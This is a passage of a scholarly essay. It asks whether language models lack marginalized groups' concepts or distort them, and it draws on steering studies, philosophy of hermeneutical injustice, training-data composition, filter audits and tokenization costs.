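Models can do even better than they do when a prompt names the culture. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal state, from features that a person can inspect. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Using 4,334 statements about 22 countries, they picked the features whose activity best indicated which country a statement described. One such feature, shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, responds to olives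 and olive oil. They averaged the features for each country, subtracted the average for the other countries, and converted the result back into a steering vector.

When the prompt named no country, about 60 percent of responses from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 were closest to the American or British profile. Two language models compared the responses it gave with steering alone to those it gave when the prompt named the country. They rated the steered responses more faithful in 48 percent of comparisons and less faithful in 24 percent, and rated their cultural details rarer in 53 percent and less rare in 17 percent. Combining steering with naming the country did better still.

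The results varied by country. For Thailand, steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness. For Egypt, it won 5 and lost 11, and it helped only when the prompt also named the country. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that models often have rare cultural knowledge that ordinary prompts do not bring out. This is plausible, but a judge with little information about Thai customs may not be able to distinguish rare customs from invented ones.

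### Are these tests too easy?

The main objection is that most of this evidence concerns names, cities, recipes and drinking ages. A model can identify Sergey as a Russian name without being able to represent how a Russian family argues, let alone what it is like to belong to a despised minority in Russia. Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark uses "simple examples", and LocQA does not cover values or norms.

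*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) gives the objection a theoretical basis. Midwestern Americans say "pop" for fizzy drinks, and other people know this about them. A system that collects statements such as "people in this group believe that..." learns what people say about the group, which Zhou and colleagues regard as learning stereotypes. They suggest calling the aim of most such work localization, a useful but more modest goal than cultural competence.

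The best reply comes from *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), which presents 9,261 scenarios about how to behave under the norms of 75 countries. In one, a guest at an Indonesian birthday party hands the host a present, and the model has to say what the host should do with it. The correct answer is to set it aside and open it later. Naming the country raised the share of free-text answers that fit the local norm in all three models, by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points, to between 58 and 75 percent. The advantage of English-speaking countries shrank from more than 20 points to less than 9.

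Arif and colleagues also showed that a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. When the prompt stated a false norm for the country, the share of fitting answers from Llama fell to 18 percent. When they blocked the model from reading the false norm, the share rose to 58 percent, almost exactly the same as when the prompt stated no norm.

The strongest evidence against this view comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 named societies find 150 everyday scenarios, and compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. The differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey. The models were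 also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Prompts in the local language helped only modestly. Eriksson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models lack the information or the prompts fail to elicit it.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Arif and colleagues took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website that describes each country's customs, so every norm they used had already been written down. In the survey, the models did best on kissing and flirting, and worst on behaviors such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss vulgar behavior more explicitly in text. If so, models have the norms that people explain in writing but are weak on those that seem too obvious to explain.

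Values are also harder to elicit than facts. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found that naming the country brought the answers of GPT-4 and its immediate successors closer to national survey results for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but not for the rest. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three small models along two dimensions, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. Moving a model along one dimension also moved it 72 to 81 percent as far along the other. The two are correlated in real populations too, but it would be hard to steer a model this way to match a country that is both secular and concerned with security.

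None of these studies tests experiences of oppression, and the remedy they suggest may not work for such experiences. Any user can name her country, and a word like "lira" was enough to change the model's answers. Carmita Wood could have told a chatbot that she was a woman who worked in a laboratory, but these studies don't show that such a cue would have a similar effect.

### What the view predicts

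If models have the concepts, they should succeed once a prompt names the culture or group, and further training should help even when it includes no text about that culture or group. Arif and colleagues found some evidence for the second prediction. They trained models on examples in which the prompt stated a false norm. The share of fitting answers to such prompts rose to between 85 and 93 percent, even for countries that were not in the examples. The models can't have learned those countries' norms from the new training.

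A model that fails even when the prompt names the culture may still have the concept, since Khanuja and colleagues found that steering their models worked better than naming the culture. But the view predicts nothing if its defenders can explain every failure by saying that a better method would have worked. The view would be less plausible for a particular concept if naming the group, steering and retraining on other groups all failed, but a few pages of text about the concept worked.

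Some gaps look like missing knowledge. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) took vague questions that Koreans had asked about photographs and rewrote them to be explicit. Missing cultural knowledge caused 19.0 percent of the errors that remained, up from 12.7 percent before the rewriting. One photograph showed orange sandbags placed along a rural road for winter snow. Korean drivers would recognize them, but models took them for safety markers or wasp traps.

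## The view that the problem is distortion and not absence

A model can be trained on plenty of text about a group, use the group's own words without prompting, and still misrepresent it. On the third view, this is the usual failure. The model has the concepts that marginalized people need, but outsiders' ideas about these people shape most of what it writes. The view comes from philosophers who accept much of Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice but think it overemphasizes missing concepts.

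### Concepts that crowd out better ones

Falbo's main example is the case of Brock Turner, a Stanford University swimmer who sexually assaulted Chanel Miller while she was unconscious. Everyone involved had the concept of a rapist, and Miller knew what had happened to her. But Turner's father wrote to the judge about his son's swimming and inner strength, and a childhood friend wrote that Turner was "not a monster" and that rape on campuses "isn't always because people are rapists". The judge sentenced Turner to six months in jail, and he served three.

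Falbo blames two distorting ideas: the picture of a rapist as a creep, a loner or a stranger, and the picture of the "golden boy" as a popular, privileged young athlete who could do no wrong. Many people treat "rapist" and "golden boy" as opposites, though no definition makes them incompatible. As the philosopher Kate Manne puts it, they reason that golden boys are not rapists, that this man is a golden boy, and that he is therefore not a rapist. Someone who thinks this way can still have a competent grasp of the word "rapist", just as a person can know what fruit is and be surprised to learn that an avocado is one.

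Falbo calls this *positive* hermeneutical injustice because bad concepts cause it, in contrast to the *negative* kind in Carmita Wood's case. On Falbo's reading, Miller's case falls outside Fricker's definition because everyone could understand the accusation and no shared concept was missing.

Fricker's 2016 paper predates Falbo's but suggests how Fricker might respond to it. It discusses "white ignorance", Charles Mills's term for white people's self-serving failure to grasp the situation of Black people. Fricker says that a racist who has every concept he needs but won't apply them honestly is at fault in his beliefs, and that this is not hermeneutical injustice because no shared concept is missing. She could say the same about Turner's defenders. Her disagreement with Falbo is therefore partly about what to call hermeneutical injustice, and under either label a new word would not have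 helped Miller. Fricker had not overlooked distortion, since her original book also discusses the novelist Edmund White, who grew up gay in the 1950s among stereotypes of homosexuality as a sickness.

### Concepts that outsiders do not share

Other critics start from groups that have made good concepts of their own. Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, objects that Fricker treats a missing concept as missing for everybody. Gay people had ways of telling each other that they were oppressed long before anyone said "homophobia". For Medina, it makes little sense to call an experience unintelligible without saying to whom. How a hearer fails to understand also matters. Some hearers have no idea what a woman is talking about when she says she feels harassed, and others tell her that she is overreacting to "harmless flirting".

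In *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, Goetze (2018) attributes much of this dispute to the phrase "collective hermeneutical resource". Medina took it to include every group's concepts, so a good concept in one group would fill the gap. Fricker means only the concepts shared across groups, which can leave out one that a single group has made and uses every day. Goetze calls making such concepts hermeneutical dissent. One of his examples is Tyler Ford, an agender activist whose own community understands what it is to have no gender, while strangers keep trying to work out which gender Ford "really" is.

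Goetze's own departure from Fricker concerns the harm. She wavers between saying that victims cannot understand their experience and saying that they cannot get it across. He treats these as two forms of one harm, a lack of intelligibility at a crucial moment, and classifies cases by who has the concept:

| Goetze's name | Who has the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effacement | Nobody | Carmita Wood, before Farley's group met |
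| Isolation | Only the person | The last survivor of a people with its own understanding of hunting |
| Separation | Another group | Wendy Sanford, who blamed herself for her depression after giving birth until feminists explained postpartum depression to her |
| Ghettoization | The person and her own group | Caribbean immigrants in postwar Britain, who saw themselves as citizens while white Britons argued over whether to accept them |
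| Exportation | The person and another group | Sanford trying to explain the idea to her conservative husband (imagined) |
| Obstruction | The person, her own group and some others | Sanford later on, when the idea has spread but some people still resist it (imagined) |

Effacement is the only case where a model could have nothing to learn from. In most other cases, a group already uses the concept, and if its members write about it, their account can enter the training text alongside what outsiders say about them. Before a friend took Sanford to a meeting, a chatbot might even have helped her by telling her what feminists already knew.

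People in dominant positions sometimes refuse to learn a concept that they could learn. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, Pohlhaus (2012) calls this willful hermeneutical ignorance and arrives at the idea by criticizing Fricker's reading of the trial of Tom Robinson, the Black man falsely accused of rape in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Fricker holds that a hearer who fails to understand in a case of hermeneutical injustice is normally not to blame, but Pohlhaus describes a hearer who is to blame for refusing to learn.

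In *A Cautionary Tale*, Dotson (2012) focuses on what such refusals do to the speaker. She defines epistemic exclusion as an infringement on people's agency that reduces their ability to take part in a community of knowers. Her term "contributory injustice", as Falbo explains it, covers hearers who keep using prejudiced concepts although marginalized communities have already developed better ones, which prevents the speakers from adding to the resources everyone shares. Dotson also objects that Fricker seems to assume everyone depends equally on a single set of resources, though Fricker denies this.

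Falbo goes further than Medina, Pohlhaus and Dotson. On her reading, all three still describe a gap in the dominant group's concepts, whereas in Miller's case that group had the concept too.

### Right words, wrong picture

None of these philosophers was writing about language models, but the view carries over fairly easily. Training pushes a model to predict what people write, whoever they are. If outsiders wrote most of the text about being agender, a model may pick up the word from agender people but most of its associations from outsiders. *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, by Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024), suggests that language models can be used to expose bias in prototypes, the typical examples people associate with a concept. The monstrous stranger in Falbo's case is a biased prototype, and it can do damage even when the concept's definition is correct.

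In *From Conceptual Lacuna to Conceptual Distortion*, Delgado-Verges (2026) discusses the Neurodiversity Movement, which treats conditions such as autism as natural variation, and Mad Pride, which reclaims madness as an identity. She argues that the concepts these movements developed can become distorted and add to the injustice they were meant to relieve. A model could distort the concept of neurodivergence by using the word "neurodivergent" throughout an answer that describes an autistic woman as a list of deficits. It could also distort the concept by calling autism a superpower, although the movement says that neurodivergence can be disabling and may require support.

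Kay and colleagues give the real example of a slideshow made with Midjourney, an image generator, which a blogger wrote about in March 2023. In it, a time traveler takes group selfies with people of the past. Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors grin in traditional dress, and Spanish conquistadors smile alongside Aztec warriors. The blogger compared the pictures with historical photographs and with how people present themselves in places such as Eastern Europe, and saw a modern American expression on every face. Kay and colleagues call this misrecognition, Medina's term for portraying a group falsely, as opposed to not seeing it at all.

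The pictures are a vivid illustration but weak evidence. Whoever made them presumably named these peoples in the prompt, so the problem isn't simply that the prompt omitted the culture. But the word "selfie" may have produced the grins, since people usually smile in selfies. If Midjourney would have drawn solemn warriors on request, smiling was only its default. An image generator can also fail in ways that a language model does not.

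The smiling warriors show that a model can produce something it had no original to copy. Kay and colleagues argue that generative models recombine patterns from their training data and can create entirely new misinterpretations. Wang (2026) claims more broadly, in the abstract of a talk, that AI models are "conceptual engineers" that revise social concepts as well as repeat existing biases. She reasons that certain models construct their own concepts to make predictions, and that these concepts differ from human ones because developing the models involves unavoidable trade-offs. Opioid risk scores may be an example. According to Pozzi, as described by Kay and colleagues, the algorithm behind the scores establishes what "addiction" means in a patient's diagnosis without human intervention.

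This argument is more convincing for risk scores than for chatbots. A hospital that adopts a risk score also adopts its definition, whereas a chatbot's odd description of a group becomes a new concept only if people start to think of the group that way. But if Wang is right about the trade-offs, even a perfectly balanced collection of text could produce a distorted model.

### Accurate by whose standard?

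Calling a description distorted implies that a more accurate one exists, and it is often unclear who decides which description is more accurate. The Turner case is easy because there are facts about what he did. Falbo deliberately stays neutral on what makes a concept distorting in general, though she mentions Ishani Maitra's suggestion that some concepts tend to lead people to bad inferences or analogies. This suggestion helps only when people can agree on which inferences are bad.

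Members of the same group often disagree. Delgado-Verges imagines two patients who both accept a diagnosis of depression. One sees it as part of who she is, shaped by her past, while the other sees it as an illness from which she hopes to recover. Psychiatry has no test that could show either to be wrong. Similarly, some members of Mad Pride call madness a gift, while others say it involves real suffering. Whatever a model says about depression, some people with depression will reject it.

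Kay and colleagues provisionally define truth as what adequate evidence can verify, or what a robust consensus between the relevant groups supports. This definition doesn't help with the two patients, who have neither adequate evidence nor a consensus. Goetze proposes looking instead at a smaller group whose members do agree. That works for classifying injustices, but a chatbot has to respond to people whose subgroup it doesn't know. The group also can't shrink to one person, since Goetze himself, following Wittgenstein, doubts that a concept invented by one person alone would have a definite meaning.

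A group's own view cannot simply be the standard either. Before the feminist meeting, Sanford and her husband both blamed her for her depression. The better account came from people whose politics she did not share. Goetze therefore asks hearers to understand a dissenting interpretation before criticizing it, but not to accept it uncritically.

Medina's work suggests a more promising answer. He insists that every public contains several voices. If so, a model that presents one voice as the view of the whole group is inaccurate, even if some members agree with every word. People can check for this error without settling what depression really is. They can also check whether a model reports a movement's position correctly. A model's claim that the Neurodiversity Movement denies that anyone needs support would be wrong, whatever the truth about autism. This standard makes many charges of distortion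 testable, but it is incomplete because somebody still has to decide which voices to include and how much space to give them. Under this standard, members' rejection of a description is strong evidence against it, but not proof.

### Who commits the injustice

Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the conventional account of epistemic injustice involves only human actors, but they extend it to algorithms because algorithms consume, curate and produce information. This extension is easier than it seems for hermeneutical injustice, which Fricker calls "a purely structural phenomenon with no individual perpetrator". A model could therefore be part of the structure without being guilty of anything.

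Medina thinks this lets people off too lightly. Fricker compared hermeneutical gaps to holes in the ozone layer, which burn whoever lives under them. Medina points out that people cause ozone holes through accumulated careless behavior, and he thinks they cause hermeneutical gaps the same way. Fricker grants that individuals can be culpable for their part in a broader injustice, but she denies that this makes them perpetrators of the whole. Her description seems to fit most of what AI developers do. An engineer who picks a convenient dataset, for example, contributes a small part of an injustice that no single person committed.

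Willful ignorance is different because it requires somebody who refuses. A model could refuse in Pohlhaus's sense only if it could recognize that a better concept was available and had some reason to ignore it, and a picture of grinning samurai is no evidence of either. A company that dismisses complaints from the people its product misdescribes does fit Pohlhaus's description. *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (Mason 2011) distinguishes the injustice that marginalized people suffer from the blameworthy ignorance of the dominant group. The injustice can happen in a model's output while the blame lies with the people behind the model. Users can share the blame if they believe the model over the person it describes.

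### How to tell distortion from absence

If the view is right, models should use a group's vocabulary fluently and define it correctly, yet still describe the group in ways that many members reject. Some researchers have tested this by comparing models' portrayals with members' own accounts. Naming the group should help less than it would if the model just had the wrong default, and could even make the portrayal worse, because the name may evoke outsiders' picture of the group. Veselovsky and colleagues found a hint of this when naming the country led to more stereotyped stories.

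More data alone should also do little to fix the distortion. Falbo argues that filling gaps is not enough while people still use distorting concepts, and that they have to unlearn those concepts, probably through large social movements. If a few thousand pages by agender writers were added to a model's training data, the model would still learn from everything outsiders had already written about agender people. Changing the proportions of insider and outsider text might work much better than only adding more, and so might post-training that penalized distorted descriptions.

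Falbo's example also suggests a direct test. A researcher could give a model two accounts of the same assault, identical except that the attacker is a loner in one and a swimmer on a scholarship in the other, and ask whether each man is a rapist. A model that lacked the concept would do badly on both, while one with a distorted concept would answer plainly about the loner but hedge about the swimmer.

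## Whether marginalized experiences are missing from the training data

People can partly check whether a concept is missing from the text that models learn from. The leading AI companies don't publish their training text, but researchers have built open collections that are probably similar. Most of these draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. A concept could be missing from such a collection because the people who use the concept never put it online, or because a filter removed it. It could also appear only in text so poor that a model would learn little from it, or learn something false.

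### Text per speaker

About 40 percent of the documents in Common Crawl were in English, according to *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025). The share is often higher in finished training sets. English makes up 55 percent of the 30 trillion tokens in the open collection described in *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) and 67 percent of the training text for the multilingual models in *MrBERT* (2026).

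Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers but made up only 0.0127 percent of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. Amharic, with about 35 million, made up 0.0046 percent. These figures come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that relays Common Crawl's statistics. (The 1.7 billion in the title is a preliminary estimate, and the report documents speaker numbers for only seven of its 122 languages.) English has roughly 1.13 billion speakers, according to Voronoi's *Visualizing the Most Used Languages on the Internet*. On these numbers, English has about 180 times as many pages per speaker as Gujarati and 270 times as many as Amharic.

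Two other sources allow similar comparisons. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) gives the size of Wikipedia in several languages, and *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) counts words in an earlier version of the HPLT collection. The speaker numbers are approximate:

| Language | Text | Speakers | Text per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.7 GB of Wikipedia | 1.13 billion | 9 letters |
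| Javanese | 50.7 MB of Wikipedia | 69 million | less than 1 letter |
| Dutch | 71 billion words from the web | 25 million | 2,900 words |
| Northern Sotho (South Africa) | 5.3 million words from the web | 5 million | 1 word |

The figure for English includes second-language speakers, so the gap between native speakers of English and Javanese is wider than the table shows.

Published counts for small languages are not always reliable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, an older collection, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese. The Javanese figure is hard to believe, because Javanese Wikipedia alone probably has more than ten million tokens. The 600,000 may be a count of pages instead of tokens.

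How much text a language has online seems to depend more on support from schools, governments and media than on its number of speakers. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) found that 100 of the 160 languages in Common Crawl were large languages with such institutional support, and that large languages without it barely appeared. Part of this pattern may come from the software that labels Common Crawl's pages by language. According to Vaughan (2025), an engineer at Common Crawl, it can identify only 160 languages, so a page in any other language can't be counted under that language.

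### A small share can be a lot of text

Welsh makes up only about 0.015 percent of the *MrBERT* training text, but that is 946 million tokens, as much text as several thousand long books. Basque makes up 0.02 percent of the non-English part of HPLT 3.0, which is 3.2 billion tokens.

The amount of text in a language probably matters most for whether a model can learn a concept. A concept mentioned once in every ten million words would appear about 7,000 times in the Dutch text in the table, and quite possibly never in the Northern Sotho text. The language's share of the training data matters more for what a model does by default, because 7,000 mentions of a Dutch idea are still few compared with everything English speakers have written on the same subject. A low percentage is therefore better evidence that a model will neglect a concept than that it lacks it.

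Web text doesn't include what people have only ever said aloud. Khanna and Li point out that oral traditions have sustained many African languages and their systems of knowledge for centuries but remain scarce in digital repositories. They also note that people may use a language constantly in private messages, which don't normally reach training sets either. A larger web crawl wouldn't help with either problem. Someone would have to record and transcribe the speech, and the community might not want that.

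The same is true of groups within a rich, English-speaking country. Lin Farley's group talked in English in 1975, but a model could learn what they said only because some of the women, and people who wrote about them, later recorded it.

### How filters choose the text

Developers discard much of the text they collect. Penedo and colleagues' procedure, which they applied to more than 1,000 languages, is typical. They remove pages hosted on any of a list of adult websites, extract the main text from each remaining page, and use software to guess its language. Then they keep one document from each cluster of near-duplicates. Finally, they apply rules meant to catch poor writing, such as a limit on repetition within a document. Other developers add lists of forbidden words or classifiers for toxic content.

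Small languages are most at risk when software identifies the language of a document. The program that Penedo and colleagues chose has labels for 1,880 languages, out of more than 7,000. Text in a language without a label is either lost or labeled as another language. The program also gives each document a confidence score, and developers discard documents below some threshold. For Swahili, the best results came from discarding almost 65 percent of the text labeled as Swahili. Much of this was presumably not Swahili or not worth keeping, but some may have been Swahili that scored low because it was unusual.

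Which text is unusual for a language-identification program depends on what its developers trained it on. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) report in *CommonLID* that religious texts are the main source of data for most low-resource languages in programs that cover more than a few hundred languages. Such programs are therefore likely to do worse on everyday writing. The one Penedo and colleagues used tends to favor religious text when it sorts web pages. Even in English, language-identification programs do worse on social media posts and nonstandard varieties, where one might expect people to describe their lives in their own terms.

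Penedo and colleagues decided which steps to keep by training small models with and without each step and comparing their scores on tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense. This is a sensible way to build a useful model, but it would not detect the loss of a marginalized group's writing. If a step removed most domestic workers' accounts of their employers, they would still have kept it as long as the scores went up.

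### An audit of filters for harmful text

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues published *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit of whether filters for harmful content remove text about some groups more often than text about others. They took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and picked out sentences that mention a gender or a regional origin. These sentences either contained a word such as a nationality or named a person whose gender and country of birth they could look up in Wikidata, a public database.

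They ran the sentences through four filters that developers use before training: a list of mainly racist and misogynist slurs, a list of sexual words, a toxicity classifier from an open training set called Dolma, and HateBERT, a model retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. They also tried three moderation models, Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, which check prompts and answers once a chatbot is in use. The percentages below are the sentences that each system flagged:

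| System | Used | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur list | before training | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Sexual word list | before training | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Dolma classifier | before training | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT | before training | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard | in the chatbot | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | in the chatbot | 33.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | in the chatbot | 43.6 | 68.3 |

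In Stranisci and colleagues' figures, the sexual word list was the only filter that flagged transgender mentions substantially more often than cisgender ones. The slur list flagged them less often. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and moderation models over-flag marginalized groups, but these figures support that only for the moderation models. Those models all flagged transgender mentions more often, but they affect what a chatbot may say, not what it learned.

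The word list is still a serious concern because Google's researchers used it to build C4, an influential English training set. The list matches words regardless of context, and it flagged 61.4 percent of mentions of women, compared with 47.3 percent of mentions of men. A filter like this is especially likely to remove accounts of sexual harassment, since people can hardly describe it without sexual words.

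According to the description of the method, Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If so, the percentages do not show how much text about each group the filters remove. Suppose the filters together flag 100 out of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 200 out of 1,000 about cisgender people. If the sexual word list flags 76.8 percent of the 100 and 48.5 percent of the 200, it removes 77 sentences about transgender people and 97 about cisgender people, so the group with the higher percentage loses less text.

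However, the published figures don't quite fit that description. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' percentages for a group would add up to at least 100. For cisgender mentions they add up to only 77.3, so more than a fifth of those sentences must have passed all four filters. It is therefore unclear which sentences the percentages refer to. They can't describe ordinary web text, because that would mean nearly half of all sentences about cisgender people contain words from a list of sexual terms, which is not the case.

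The most extreme results are for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations classification used here. The sexual word list flagged 99.3 percent of these mentions and Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent. Stranisci and colleagues don't give the number of sentences, saying only that every region they analyzed had at least 50. But the slur list flagged 0.2 percent, and one sentence can be that small a share only if there are at least 400 in total. The sample is therefore not tiny, though the sentences could come from a handful of websites. Ordinary writing about Guatemala or Mexico does not use sexual vocabulary 99 percent of the time, so many of the sentences may come from pornography or escort advertisements that mention nationality. If so, the filter worked as intended, and the audit is better evidence of how such pages describe Central American women than of the removal of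 their experiences.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the moderation models flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen character apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, which the Dolma classifier flagged as toxic, explains how to examine a wart. The students' reasons for keeping sentences included practical information (76 sentences), representation of a group (37) and first-person testimony (16).

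Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are not general error rates. Two students also can't represent the groups concerned. They agreed on 85 percent of sentences, but their agreement was only moderate after allowing for chance. The audit shows that common filters flag harmless text about marginalized people, but it covers only English and doesn't establish how much more of this text the filters remove than of text about other groups.

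### Text that is present but bad

For the smallest languages, the remaining text may be of lower quality than the totals suggest. Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers check samples from their collection in 23 languages. In the Bosnian sample, between 66 and 75 percent of documents were in another language, mostly Serbian, because the language-identification software had no label for Serbian in the Latin alphabet. In the Asturian sample, 19 to 31 percent were in another language, often Spanish.

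An automatic check suggests that the collections for some other languages are even worse. It classified only 2 percent of the text segments in the Sicilian collection as Sicilian and 76 percent as Italian. In the Minangkabau collection, it classified 3 percent as Minangkabau and 59 percent as Indonesian. Automatic checks make mistakes, especially with closely related languages, so the true shares of Sicilian and Minangkabau may be higher. But anyone who counted the tokens in these collections without reading them would greatly overestimate how much Sicilian or Minangkabau a model was trained on.

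Correctly labeled text can also be very narrow. Biblical websites supply practically all the documents in Bemba, a major language of Zambia, and 98 percent of those in Chokwe and Kamba. Frequent words in several of these collections include the local forms of "Jehovah", so some of the text probably comes from Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish advice on marriage and grief as well as scripture. A model could learn a good deal of Bemba from this text, but it would learn how one international religious organization talks about family life, which may differ greatly from how most Bemba families talk about it. This would be the kind of distortion the third view predicts.

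Gambling spam has also got in. A phrase meaning "soccer betting" occurs 35,000 times in the Javanese collection.

Wikipedia supplies 85 percent of the documents in Santali, a language of eastern India and its neighbors, and 76 percent of those in Ligurian, spoken around Genoa. A few active editors could therefore determine most of a model's training text in these languages. If they relied on machine translation, its mistakes would enter that text, and later translation systems could learn from them. A large edition doesn't rule this out. Minangkabau has more Wikipedia text than Javanese (85.4 MB against 50.7 MB), though it has far fewer speakers.

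The amount of machine-translated text already in the collections is harder to estimate. Oepen and colleagues' readers counted obvious machine translation as "unnatural" text, together with boilerplate and lists of words written for search engines. They also disagreed about what was unnatural. Of two people who read the Czech sample, one judged 34 percent of the documents unnatural and the other 1 percent. The HPLT project itself also machine-translates high-quality English documents to create extra training text for underrepresented languages. This may well teach a model better grammar and a larger vocabulary, but the ideas still come from the people who wrote the English, so the translations can't supply a concept that English speakers never wrote about.

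### From missing text to missing concepts

The evidence for a shortage of text is much stronger than the evidence that filters disproportionately remove marginalized groups' writing. Corruption is severe in some small languages, but Oepen and colleagues found very little in Catalan, so having less text than English doesn't inevitably lead to it.

None of this proves that a trained model lacks a particular concept, because the model could have learned it from text in another language. Filtering by a word list might delete thousands of pages about being transgender and leave thousands of others. A few good pages might even be enough for a model to learn from in a collection that is mostly spam. But a language can also have billions of tokens of news and advertising without one honest description of being a servant.

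A better test would start from the concept instead of the language. HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb2 are public, so a researcher could search them for the Akan term *sunsum*, its variant spellings, and common paraphrases. The researcher could then read the passages to see who wrote them and whether they use the idea or only define it. If the search found hardly any passages in any language, premise 2 of the argument for missing concepts would hold for *sunsum*. Testing premise 3, that a model needs many examples, would still require an experiment on a model trained on the same text.

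## Whether tokenization removes concepts or only makes them costly

After a developer filters the training text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and in many languages the splits fall inside words or even inside single characters. If a model only ever receives *sunsum*, the word for one of the Akan concepts discussed earlier, as a string of fragments, it might never learn that they form a word. Or it might learn the word well, in which case it would have the concept but need more tokens to read and write it.

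### How a tokenizer learns where to cut

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage devised in 1994 to compress data. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) describes how it works. The vocabulary starts as a list of single characters. An algorithm counts every pair of neighboring tokens in a sample of text, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

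Suppose the sample contains "soul" six times, "soup" four times and *sunsum* once, and there is room for four merges:

| Merge | Most common pair | Count | soul | soup | sunsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | s o u l | s o u p | s u n s u m |
| 1 | s + o | 10 | so u l | so u p | s u n s u m |
| 2 | so + u | 10 | sou l | sou p | s u n s u m |
| 3 | sou + l | 6 | soul | sou p | s u n s u m |
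| 4 | sou + p | 4 | soul | soup | s u n s u m |

At the first merge, "o + u" also occurs ten times, so the algorithm takes the earlier pair. All four merges go to English words, so each English word is now one token, while *sunsum* still takes six. Its most common pair, "s + u", occurs only twice and would have been merged next. Real vocabularies have 100,000 tokens or more, but rare words still get fewer merges. A real tokenizer might well split *sunsum* into "sun" and "sum", which are common in English but unrelated to the word's meaning.

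Most tokenizers now begin with bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. There are only 256 possible bytes, so a small starting vocabulary can spell anything in any script. But UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for a plain English letter and three for a Hindi or Amharic character. Without merges, an Amharic character therefore takes three tokens, while an English letter takes one.

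Some tokenizers that do not fall back on bytes remove text by replacing whatever is missing from their vocabulary with an "unknown" token, so the model cannot tell different words apart. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, found that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, does this to as much as half of the text in non-Latin scripts. The loss can look like efficiency, because one unknown token may replace a long stretch of text. Churchill and Skiena report that T5, a Google model from 2019, needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English, and they presume that its vocabulary has many Chinese characters. But their own breakdown of that vocabulary lists only ten three-byte characters, and nearly all Chinese characters in common use are three bytes long, so T5 was almost certainly discarding the Chinese. No model could learn a concept from text that its tokenizer had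 erased, but tokenizers that start from bytes, including OpenAI's, never erase text in this way.

### The token premium

The usual measure of the extra cost is the token premium:

premium = tokens in the translation ÷ tokens in the English original

In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) calculated the premium for 120 pieces of Python tutoring, from error messages to short lessons. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba had a premium of 2.37, meaning it needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English for the same content. GPT-4o's context window, the amount of text it can take in at a time, is 128,000 tokens, so a Yoruba conversation can hold only as much content as about 54,000 tokens of English (128,000 ÷ 2.37). Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but tokenizers probably handle its tone marks and the dots under some letters badly. The 2.37 figure is provisional because Roy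 and colleagues relied on machine translation for Yoruba.

The premium depends on the tokenizer as much as on the language. Bengali's premium was 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but 4.50 and 4.44 with the tokenizers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B. A school that runs an open model on its own computers to avoid fees would instead need more memory and time. These figures understate the premium for Bengali text because the lessons keep error names such as "TypeError" in English. In the items written mostly in Bengali script, the GPT-4o premium averaged between 1.79 and 2.11, depending on the type of item.

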